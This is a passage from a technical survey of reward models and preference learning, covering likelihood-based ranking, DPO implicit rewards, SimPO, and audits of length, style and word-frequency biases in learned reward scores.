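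These figures come from different sets of pairs. The published core of RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and its overall score is the average of its section scores. Li instead counts each of 5,120 pairs equally. In the core, Reasoning contains 48% of the pairs but counts for a quarter of the average. Likelihood does well on code, which makes up most of that section, so counting pairs equally probably raises its score. The models also come from different families.

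The top reward model averaged 84.1% on RewardBench 2 in mid-2025. That is harder to reach than 84.1% on pairs, because most RewardBench 2 items have three wrong answers. A score that won each comparison independently with probability 0.77 would win all three 46% of the time. Comparisons within an item are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how well likelihood might do.

Adversarial pairs are also difficult for models that give a verdict in words. Shi, Liu and colleagues (*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026) had 11 open models judge pairs from five human-labelled datasets, showing each pair in both orders. With a standard prompt, average accuracy was 83.1% on ordinary instruction-following pairs and 61.7% on adversarial ones. The low accuracy of likelihood on adversarial pairs may therefore reflect the difficulty of the pairs as well as a flaw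 in the score.

The judges were more accurate when they were given a good answer for comparison. With an answer written by GPT-4o and explicit instructions on how to use it, accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose to 74.9%. The average over all five datasets was 79.1%, compared with 71% to 75% without an example answer, depending on the prompt. Unlike likelihood and reward models, this method requires a strong model or a person to answer every question first.

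Li tested one model family, one benchmark and one scoring rule. The experiment did not include PMI, the plain sum or a reward model, so it cannot show which of them would have ranked these pairs best. Li suggests comparing likelihood with reward models as future work.

### Likelihood after preference training

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference-trained chat models give good answers a higher probability than bad ones. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters, including two trained with DPO. On AlpacaFarm, a set of ranked answers to instructions, ranking accuracy was only 53% to 54% with length-normalised log-likelihood and 40% to 42% with the plain sum.

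The sum did worse than guessing, probably because preferred answers are usually longer, as Chen and colleagues note, and every extra token lowers the sum. Picking the answer with the lower sum would be right about 58% to 60% of the time, more often than the mean, without measuring quality.

These figures are far below the 77% that Li found for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The models tested here were older, but the answer pairs probably also contribute to the gap, since many RewardBench pairs compare working code with buggy code.

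Chen and colleagues measured the chat models' accuracy by comparing final probabilities rather than implicit rewards, so the low accuracy does not mean that the implicit rewards were equally poor. They argue that the final probabilities matter more in practice because they determine what the model writes.

A short derivation shows how training can improve the implicit reward without correcting the order of the probabilities. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one, so a positive c means that the reference model has the order wrong. The gap between the two implicit rewards is

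gap = β [ log P(chosen | q) − log P(rejected | q) + c ]

The trained model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability when the difference between the two log-probabilities is zero or more, and therefore when the gap is at least βc. Since the DPO loss is −log σ(gap), the order is right exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

In the headache example, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −21.6 to the specific advice (C) and −16.0 to the generic advice (B). If people prefer C, c is 5.6. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.45 before C becomes as probable as B. If both answers were ten times as long with the same log-probabilities per token, c would be 56 and the loss would have to fall below 0.004. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

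Even perfect training would not always correct the order. If a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, the ideal model satisfies

P*(chosen | q) / P*(rejected | q) = [ P_ref(chosen | q) / P_ref(rejected | q) ] × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

For the headache pair, C overtakes B only if more than 64% of people prefer C, and for the longer version, only if more than 99.6% do. The reference model's probabilities can therefore outweigh a clear majority of human judgements. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference, which makes the order easier to correct.

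This limit accounts for only part of the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that perfect training could have achieved on AlpacaFarm, using the share of people who preferred each answer and a range of values for β. The median was at least 73% for each model and 97% or more for most, far above the 53% to 54% they observed.

Actual training stopped much too early to reach that level. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tracked 1,000 of its training pairs. When its loss on new data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from wider gaps on pairs already in the right order. Training on the preferred answers alone did not help much either, which fits the weak results for imitation on ranked tasks. Such training gives the model no information about how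 the two answers compare.

Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of how well such a model writes. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's new answers with a baseline during training. At first, the model won more of these comparisons as its ranking accuracy rose. Once it had moved far from the reference model, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its win rate fell.

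## Training comparisons that change one element

Published reward models usually differ in several ways at once, as did the preference and imitation models that Askell and colleagues compared, so it is hard to tell why one does better than another. In October 2024, the best model from Wang and colleagues averaged 94.1% on RewardBench and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averaged 93.8%, but the Skywork model led by 91.4% to 85.7% on the Chat Hard section. Most of that lead came from pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. On pairs labelled by people, the two models were within about two points of each other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data, but the two models also differed in size and model family.

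Researchers can separate such causes by training two models that are alike except in one element.

### Judging without generating

Razin and colleagues changed only how the reward is computed. They trained one reward model with a scalar head and another with the implicit reward, starting both from the same language model and using the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards usually rank new answers less accurately than scalar heads do, which is puzzling because the two designs are so similar.

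One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn than a scalar one. Raising an answer's implicit reward also makes the model more likely to write that answer, whereas a scalar head is trained only to recognise it. If correct answers are harder to write than to check, the implicit reward should be less accurate.

Razin and colleagues' proof that a model can rank correct answers it almost never writes shows that this reasoning fails. An implicit reward can put every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one even if

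P(correct answer | q) ≤ P_ref(correct answer | q) × exp(δ/β)

When δ and β are both 0.1, the right-hand factor is about 2.7. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, the trained model may rank every pair correctly and still write a correct answer fewer than three times in a million.

The proof shows that such a model exists but not that training will find it, so the researchers also tested whether reward models could learn to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route only requires looking up each step, but finding one can be very hard. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points each. The chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected answer an invalid one.

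On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the scalar head 98.0%. The difference amounts to two or three networks, which is too small to show that the implicit reward is better. Although the model behind the implicit reward could rank routes, it produced no valid ones when the researchers asked it to write a route for each network, even for the networks in its training data.

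This result concerns ranking accuracy, so a gap between writing answers and checking them could still help explain why chat models trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF, as other researchers have argued.

### Shared meaning and shared words

Razin and colleagues derive their own explanation by working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of another answer. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the hidden representations fixed, so training changes only the scalar head or the unembedding matrix.

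With a scalar head, the change in another answer's score is

change = η g × ⟨h, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g is one minus the predicted probability of the label, and h is the other answer's representation. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

In the earlier headache example, the specific advice had the representation (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and the generic advice had (1.0, −1.0, 0.5), a difference of (−0.5, 0, 1.5). A training step that favors the specific advice widens the gap between these two answers by 2.5ηg. Suppose that paraphrases of them, with entirely different words, have the representations (0.6, −0.9, 1.8) and (0.9, −1.1, 0.6). The same step widens the gap between the paraphrases by 1.95ηg, nearly four-fifths as much. The formula uses the answers' representations rather than their words, so the step has a similar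 effect on any wording that the network represents similarly.

An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which sum to 1, so raising one lowers at least one other. Suppose someone asks whether a statement is true, and the possible answers are "yes", "sure", "no" and "never". In the training pair, "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. One training step multiplies the odds of "yes" against the two unseen answers by 1.5 and divides the odds of "no" against them by 1.5. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

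| Answer | Role in training | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Chosen | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.22 |
| no | Rejected | 0.15 | 0.083 | −0.59 |
| sure | Unseen | 0.30 | 0.250 | −0.18 |
| never | Unseen | 0.05 | 0.042 | −0.18 |

The reward for "sure" falls, even though it means the same as "yes". The reward for "never" falls by exactly the same factor, because the step changes only the rows of the unembedding matrix for "yes" and "no". The two unseen answers remain tied however long training continues.

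The theorem on unseen tokens generalises this example. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, that every training and test answer is a single token, that no test answer appeared as an answer in training, that both reward models can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, with ties counted as half right.

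After enough training, the scalar head is guaranteed to rank correctly every new pair that a particular reference head ranks correctly. The reference head is the one with the smallest weights among all heads that score every chosen training answer at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. This guarantee may be of little use if the network's representations do not place "sure" near "yes".

With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than a tie. The effect of training on a chosen answer is then a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the chosen answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient:

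coefficient = s − P(new token in the chosen token's place) − P(chosen token in the new token's place) + overlap

The first term, s, is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the products of each token's probabilities in the two places. In the example above, the overlap is 0.365 before the step. The coefficient for "yes" against "yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.365 = 0.365, and for "sure" against "yes" it is 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.365 = −0.435. A synonym loses reward because it would fit well in the same place. Tokens in the rejected answer have the opposite effect, so a new answer loses reward if it shares words with the rejected answer.

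### Agreement in new words

To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer answers that agreed with statements from a dataset about personality. The training data had four chosen answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones, such as "My judgement: never". This time the researchers trained the whole network, using four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the models on paraphrases, including "My response would be absolutely" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

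Both kinds of reward model ranked all the original answers correctly, even for new statements. On the paraphrases, the scalar heads were still 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were right in about 2% of cases. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% is far below guessing, so something learned in training made the implicit rewards reverse the order. The wording of the answers may have contributed, because both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", which began only rejected answers in training. By the formula above, sharing that opening word should lower their reward. With only two paraphrases on each side, such a coincidence can affect almost every pair. The experiment shows that an implicit reward can fail completely when the wording changes, but the 2% accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how often it fails on ordinary text.

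### Chat, translation, mathematics and code

The researchers then used more realistic data and six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models separately on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat answers, and on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. Each test set had 200 pairs, and the table gives ranking accuracy averaged over the six models and three training runs of each.

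| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
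| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |

After training on chat, the scalar head did better than the implicit reward on new chat answers, whether original, paraphrased or translated. It did better in all 18 comparisons on the original answers and all 18 on the paraphrases. Both designs had fitted more than 99% of their training pairs, so too little training does not explain the implicit reward's worse results. Its disadvantage on the original test answers also fits the theory, since those answers are similar in kind to the training answers but use different words.

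The scalar head was more accurate than the implicit reward on reworded answers, but in this test paraphrasing also lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, about as much as it lowered the implicit reward's.

When models trained on chat were tested on mathematics or code, the implicit reward averaged 72.0% across the three tests, against 62.1% for the head. It did better on the two RewardBench sets and tied with the head on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward again did better on code, but neither design ranked chat answers better than guessing.

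Razin and colleagues do not establish the reason for this advantage. Li found that plain likelihood already ranks code well, but an implicit reward starts at zero for every answer, so any ability it has to rank code must have come through the preference training.

The largest difference, 98.8% against 51.5% on RewardBench mathematics, also needs careful interpretation. All the chosen answers in that set are reference solutions, so a scalar head could score well partly by recognising their writing style. Two hundred pairs is also a small sample for any one test, and repeating the training three times does not reduce the resulting sampling error.

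Two further changes, made with an 8-billion-parameter model, tested other possible causes. In the first, the scalar head read the average representation of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last token's. In the second, the implicit reward dropped the reference model and used the plain log-probability. Neither change altered the pattern. "Yes" judges behaved like scalar heads, with 71.4% on new chat answers and 61.6% on the sets from other subjects. These results support the view that the pattern depends on whether a score comes from the probabilities of the answer's own words.

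### Ratings or preferences

Wang and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of human judgement about the same prompts and answers. For each pair of answers, annotators had rated both and also stated a preference, so one model could learn from the ratings and another from the preferences. Collecting preferences directly mattered, because in early experiments the researchers had inferred them by comparing the two ratings, and the resulting Bradley–Terry models were weak.

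All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table gives their RewardBench averages.

| Training | Started from the chat model | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4% | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% | – |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

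The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from the chat model were 0.3 points apart, far too little to separate them on 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of label matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including, for preferences, how strongly the annotators preferred the winner. The evidence for using preference strength is a 1.2-point difference between models trained with the scaled and ordinary losses, which is also within the margin of error.

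Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the highest score in the table. Extrapolating the change in the network's weights after this training produced the 94.1% model. Because the combined model was trained on both kinds of label, its gain may come from the extra information rather than the order of training.

The models had similar accuracy but scored answers on very different scales. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, like the ratings it was trained on, while the 94.1% model's scores for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

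Annotators had also justified their preferences in writing, so the same data could be used to test whether training a model to explain its choices improves them. With about 6,600 examples, it did not. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained to give only the verdict.

### Length normalisation in place of a reference model

Log-ratios need a second model, and they do not match the probabilities from which the trained model writes. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the log-ratio with β times the length-normalised log-likelihood. Their loss also requires the chosen answer to win by a margin γ:

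loss = −log σ( β × mean log P(chosen | q) − β × mean log P(rejected | q) − γ )

Compared with DPO, this objective removes the reference model, divides by length and adds a margin. To separate the effects, Meng and colleagues trained versions each lacking one part. They started from two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, one they had fine-tuned on open chat data and one its developer had already trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 questions. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers, after a correction for length.

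| Training loss | Fine-tuned base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO with no margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

The comparison in the second row comes closest to changing only the score. Replacing the log-ratio with the mean log-likelihood raised the win rate by 1.7 points for the first model and 4.1 for the second. Adding the margin raised it by another 4.7 and 1.2 points, respectively. Most of SimPO's advantage over DPO therefore came from the margin for the first model and from the new score for the second.

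Removing length normalisation did much more damage, and the model began to write long, repetitive text. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The sums are −200 and −100, so training has to make the longer answer far more probable before the two scores are equal. If the score is the mean log-probability instead, both answers start at −1. Their scores also start equal in DPO, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability makes both implicit rewards zero.

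The reference model therefore has part of the effect of length normalisation. On new answers, the rank correlation between mean log-likelihood and length was 0.82 for the model trained on plain sums, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A higher correlation does not necessarily mean that a model writes longer answers, since DPO's were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

The mean also ranked new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. But raising the margin γ kept improving ranking accuracy after the win rate had begun to fall. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a model moved far from its reference. Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20%, but it also removed the term that keeps the trained model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates.

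Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives an argument for normalising by length when a model supplies the labels. Such models often favour long answers, so she supposes that the labelling model's reward is the answer's length multiplied by its true quality. Dividing by length would recover the quality. She calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from the result.

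Even if the argument's assumption holds, normalising scores by length cannot correct a label that length has already decided. Suppose a 200-token answer has a quality of 0.5 and a 100-token answer has a quality of 0.8. The labelling model's rewards, quality times length, are 100 and 80, so it marks the longer, worse answer as chosen. Training on means will still push that answer's score above the other's.

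### Pairs or single answers

SimPO is one of many losses for training a language model directly on preferences. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them under one procedure in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, first released in 2025. They started every method from the same fine-tuned model and tuned each over at least six values of β and four learning rates.

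The methods differ in their scores and their losses. Some score an answer by its log-ratio to a reference model, and others by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's length-normalised probability. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

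With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests, and the four pointwise methods won between 13.5% and 17.3%. ORPO and ASFT both use the log-odds score, but ORPO is pairwise and won 20.9%, while ASFT is pointwise and won 13.5%. DPO and ORPO are both pairwise but use different scores, and they won 19.0% and 20.9%, with overlapping error intervals. SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points, compared with the 7.5 points that Meng and colleagues had reported for a closely related model.

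With Mistral 7B, too, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. With a 3-billion-parameter model the results were mixed, and on a simple summarisation task nearly all the methods won more than 90% of comparisons.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses train the model to adjust the overall level of each prompt's scores, which does not help it rank the answers. Suppose the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3. A pairwise loss, −log σ(5 − 3), is already low at 0.13. A typical pointwise loss, −log σ(5) − log σ(−3), is 3.06, because the rejected answer's score is still positive. Lowering both scores by 4 reduces the pointwise loss to 0.63 without changing the gap. In a model with limited capacity, learning these shifts may compete with learning to order the harder pairs.

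Regression reward models also learn a general level, and they did as well as Bradley–Terry models in Wang and colleagues' data. The two findings are compatible because ratings, unlike "chosen" labels, contain information about the level.

The finding that the score is secondary does not contradict Razin and colleagues either. Both main scores here come from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, and none of the eight methods uses a scalar head. Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured a different outcome. They judged what the trained models wrote rather than how accurately the models ranked existing answers.

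### From small experiments to large reward models

The controlled experiments did not vary the amount of preference data enough to show whether more data would shrink an implicit reward's disadvantage on new wording. Razin and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters on 1,000 or 2,000 pairs, with no prompt or answer longer than 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 6,766 training pairs. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had already pre-trained preference models on more than 8 million pairs. A larger collection contains more ways of saying the same thing, which could shrink the disadvantage, though it might persist for phrasings that remain rare.

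An effect can also depend on what an experiment holds fixed. The pairwise advantage was clear at 8 billion parameters but uncertain at 3 billion, and SimPO's margin mattered much more for one starting model than for the other. Tuning can have a larger effect than the element under study. Adding and tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on the summarisation task by 43.4 points. A result from one model size and one set of training choices is therefore a limited guide to a system that differs in all of them.

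Large systems also use a reward model on answers that did not exist when its training data was collected. Wang and colleagues then trained the 70-billion-parameter chat model itself, which had an Arena-Hard score of 55.7. Their best DPO version scored 52.9. Reinforcement learning with the 94.1% reward model gave 58.6 with the PPO algorithm and 85.0 with REINFORCE. These higher scores are not clean evidence for using a separate reward model, because the reward model had also been trained on ratings, and the reinforcement-learning runs used newly written answers while DPO used a fixed set. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model, so the type of score cannot explain the 26-point difference between them.

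## Audits of length, frequency and style

A learned score may be higher for long answers because raters value the extra detail, or because training exaggerated a slight preference for length in their labels. To tell these apart, researchers compare answers of similar quality, or adjust for quality statistically, and then check whether people also prefer the longer answers.

### How much of the reward was length

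The plain sum of log-probabilities favours short answers because each extra token can only lower it, but early reward models tended to favour long ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three kinds of preference data. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, website users ranked answers to technical questions by voting. In RLCD, a language model wrote both chat replies in each pair, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for a worse reply.

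Training raised the average reward in all three cases, but answers became longer too. To see how much of the gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. For example, suppose short answers earn a reward of 0, long ones earn 1, and half the answers are long. If training adds 0.02 to every answer's reward and makes 90% of answers long, the average rises by 0.42. Had lengths stayed the same, it would have risen by only 0.02, about 5% as much.

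| Data | Mean tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain at equal length | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2.0% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53.4% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27.2% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The last column compares eight answers to the same prompt. Stack's share may be high partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

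On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model exaggerated this preference, and its scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the model had low confidence on most training pairs. Among the pairs it ranked with high confidence, most of those it got right were ones where people preferred the longer answer, and most of those it got wrong were ones where they preferred the shorter one.

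Removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often did not reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT, this eliminated the positive correlation with length, but ranking accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only to 0.62.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for closeness to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% after training with the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may also favour longer answers, but that does not fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave longer text than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons, so training towards a target length seems to have changed the content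 as well.

Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal, since a longer answer may be more informative. Their method counts any improvement that requires more words as a gain from length. The 2% figure therefore reflects only the gain in reward at a fixed length, and the answers may have improved by more.

### A regression that removes length

Length also affects the judgments of language models. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge, and its own answers are the baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when it was asked to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

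Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each question:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I )

M is the overall difference between the model and the baseline. The variable d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the term I adjusts for the question's difficulty. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length matters less.

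After the regression estimates these quantities, the researchers set d to zero, recalculate the probability for every question and average the results. Suppose M is −0.4, φ is 1 and I is zero. On a question where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Setting d to zero lowers it to σ(−0.4), or 40%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected chance would rise only to 64%.

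The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues also compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between replies from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

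Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This trick raised one GPT-4 result from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that didn't use the trick.

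### When the longer answer is better

An answer about headaches may be longer because it gives the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. Setting the length difference to zero removes credit for such useful additions as well as for padding. The regression also learns φ from ordinary differences in length. If a model's answers are longer on topics where they are more accurate, the regression attributes some of the effect of accuracy to length.

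AlpacaEval's developers originally left the judge's preference for longer answers uncorrected because the human raters in their data had a similar preference. Dubois and colleagues justify the length correction mainly by showing that corrected win rates agree more closely with Chatbot Arena. Arena users can reward length as well, so the closer agreement suggests that the judge favoured length more than they did, but not that they were wrong to value it. A corrected win rate is useful for comparing models, but it cannot show whether a particular long answer is padded.

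### Rewriting one feature at a time

Researchers can also change a feature deliberately, which gives better causal evidence than a regression on existing answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each altered answer to remove the added feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than one with the original, so that general traces of rewriting would not favour either side.

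The audit used 100 questions per feature and collected three human votes on each pair. It tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public set of preference pairs from the developer Skywork.

| Added feature | How often the reward models chose it | Disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% of pairs | Substantial |
| List formatting | 89.5%, close to the human rate | About 15% |
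| Jargon | Much more often than people did | Over 50% |
| Flattery | About as often as people did | About 41% |
| Vagueness | Much more often than people did | Over 50% |

The preferences for jargon and vagueness are better evidence of a fault in the scores than the 89.5% preference for lists, even though that preference is the largest in the table. People largely shared the preference for lists, but they chose the vague and jargon-heavy answers much less often than the scores ranked them higher.

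Disagreement between a model and people does not by itself prove that the model is biased towards a feature. If each chose the flattering answer in a random half of the pairs, they would disagree half the time even though neither favoured flattery. The reward models chose flattering answers no more often than people did, but often in different pairs. Three chat models acting as judges had a clearer bias, choosing the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

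The evidence on length from these newer reward models is fairly weak. By the bound given earlier, a test of 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so 60.1% may not differ from an even split. Length bias can still matter in training, as *Nemotron-Cascade* found in the same year with its smaller reward model.

The rewriting did not isolate each feature perfectly. In a published example, the longer version of an answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so it contains more information and more jargon. People could also vote for a tie, which the published formula counts against the altered answer. Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so this may make their preferences look more excessive than they are.

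Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they favoured it just 54.4% of the time, so the reward models appear to have amplified a slight preference. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the training labels as human preferences, but Wang and colleagues suspected that a Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences from its data. Some of the preference for jargon may therefore have come from a language model.

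Further training reduced the biases. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training penalised a feature that people liked.

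RewardBench scores hardly changed, so the debiasing did not make the models worse at ranking ordinary pairs. But a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the improvement.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Rewritten pairs reveal only the biases that researchers think to test. To search more widely, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000.

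A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked "LOVE" highest, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by the same developer ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked answers were slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

The researchers also ranked tokens by the log-probabilities of chat models. This ranking tended to favour common words such as "The" and "A", which are likely to begin a reply but do not answer the question. Reward models did not show such an extreme frequency bias, but they still tended to score more common English words higher.

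Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain the pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for how positive or negative each word was.

| Question | Models that favoured common words | The same, controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

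Much of the apparent frequency bias on the first two questions therefore came from sentiment. On the third question, which asks for the "worst", positive words are common but make poor answers, and this had hidden part of the bias. The evidence for a preference for common words is strong on the third question and mixed on the other two.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from the base model, which learned to give common words a high probability. It could also come from the raters, if they prefer familiar words, and the regressions cannot separate the two explanations.

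The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users on more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order, the reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another.

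Some differences were large. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models ranked it about 6,600th. The researchers suspect that training against harmful text caused this second gap, because the names of minority groups often appear in rejected answers. A gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain only by differences in how the rankings were collected, although EloEverything's users are not a representative sample, saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

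### The same labels on different base models

Researchers can test whether base models pass on their preferences by keeping the labels fixed and changing only the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) first retested the ten public models with 54 versions of the "best thing" and "worst thing" questions. It compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions.

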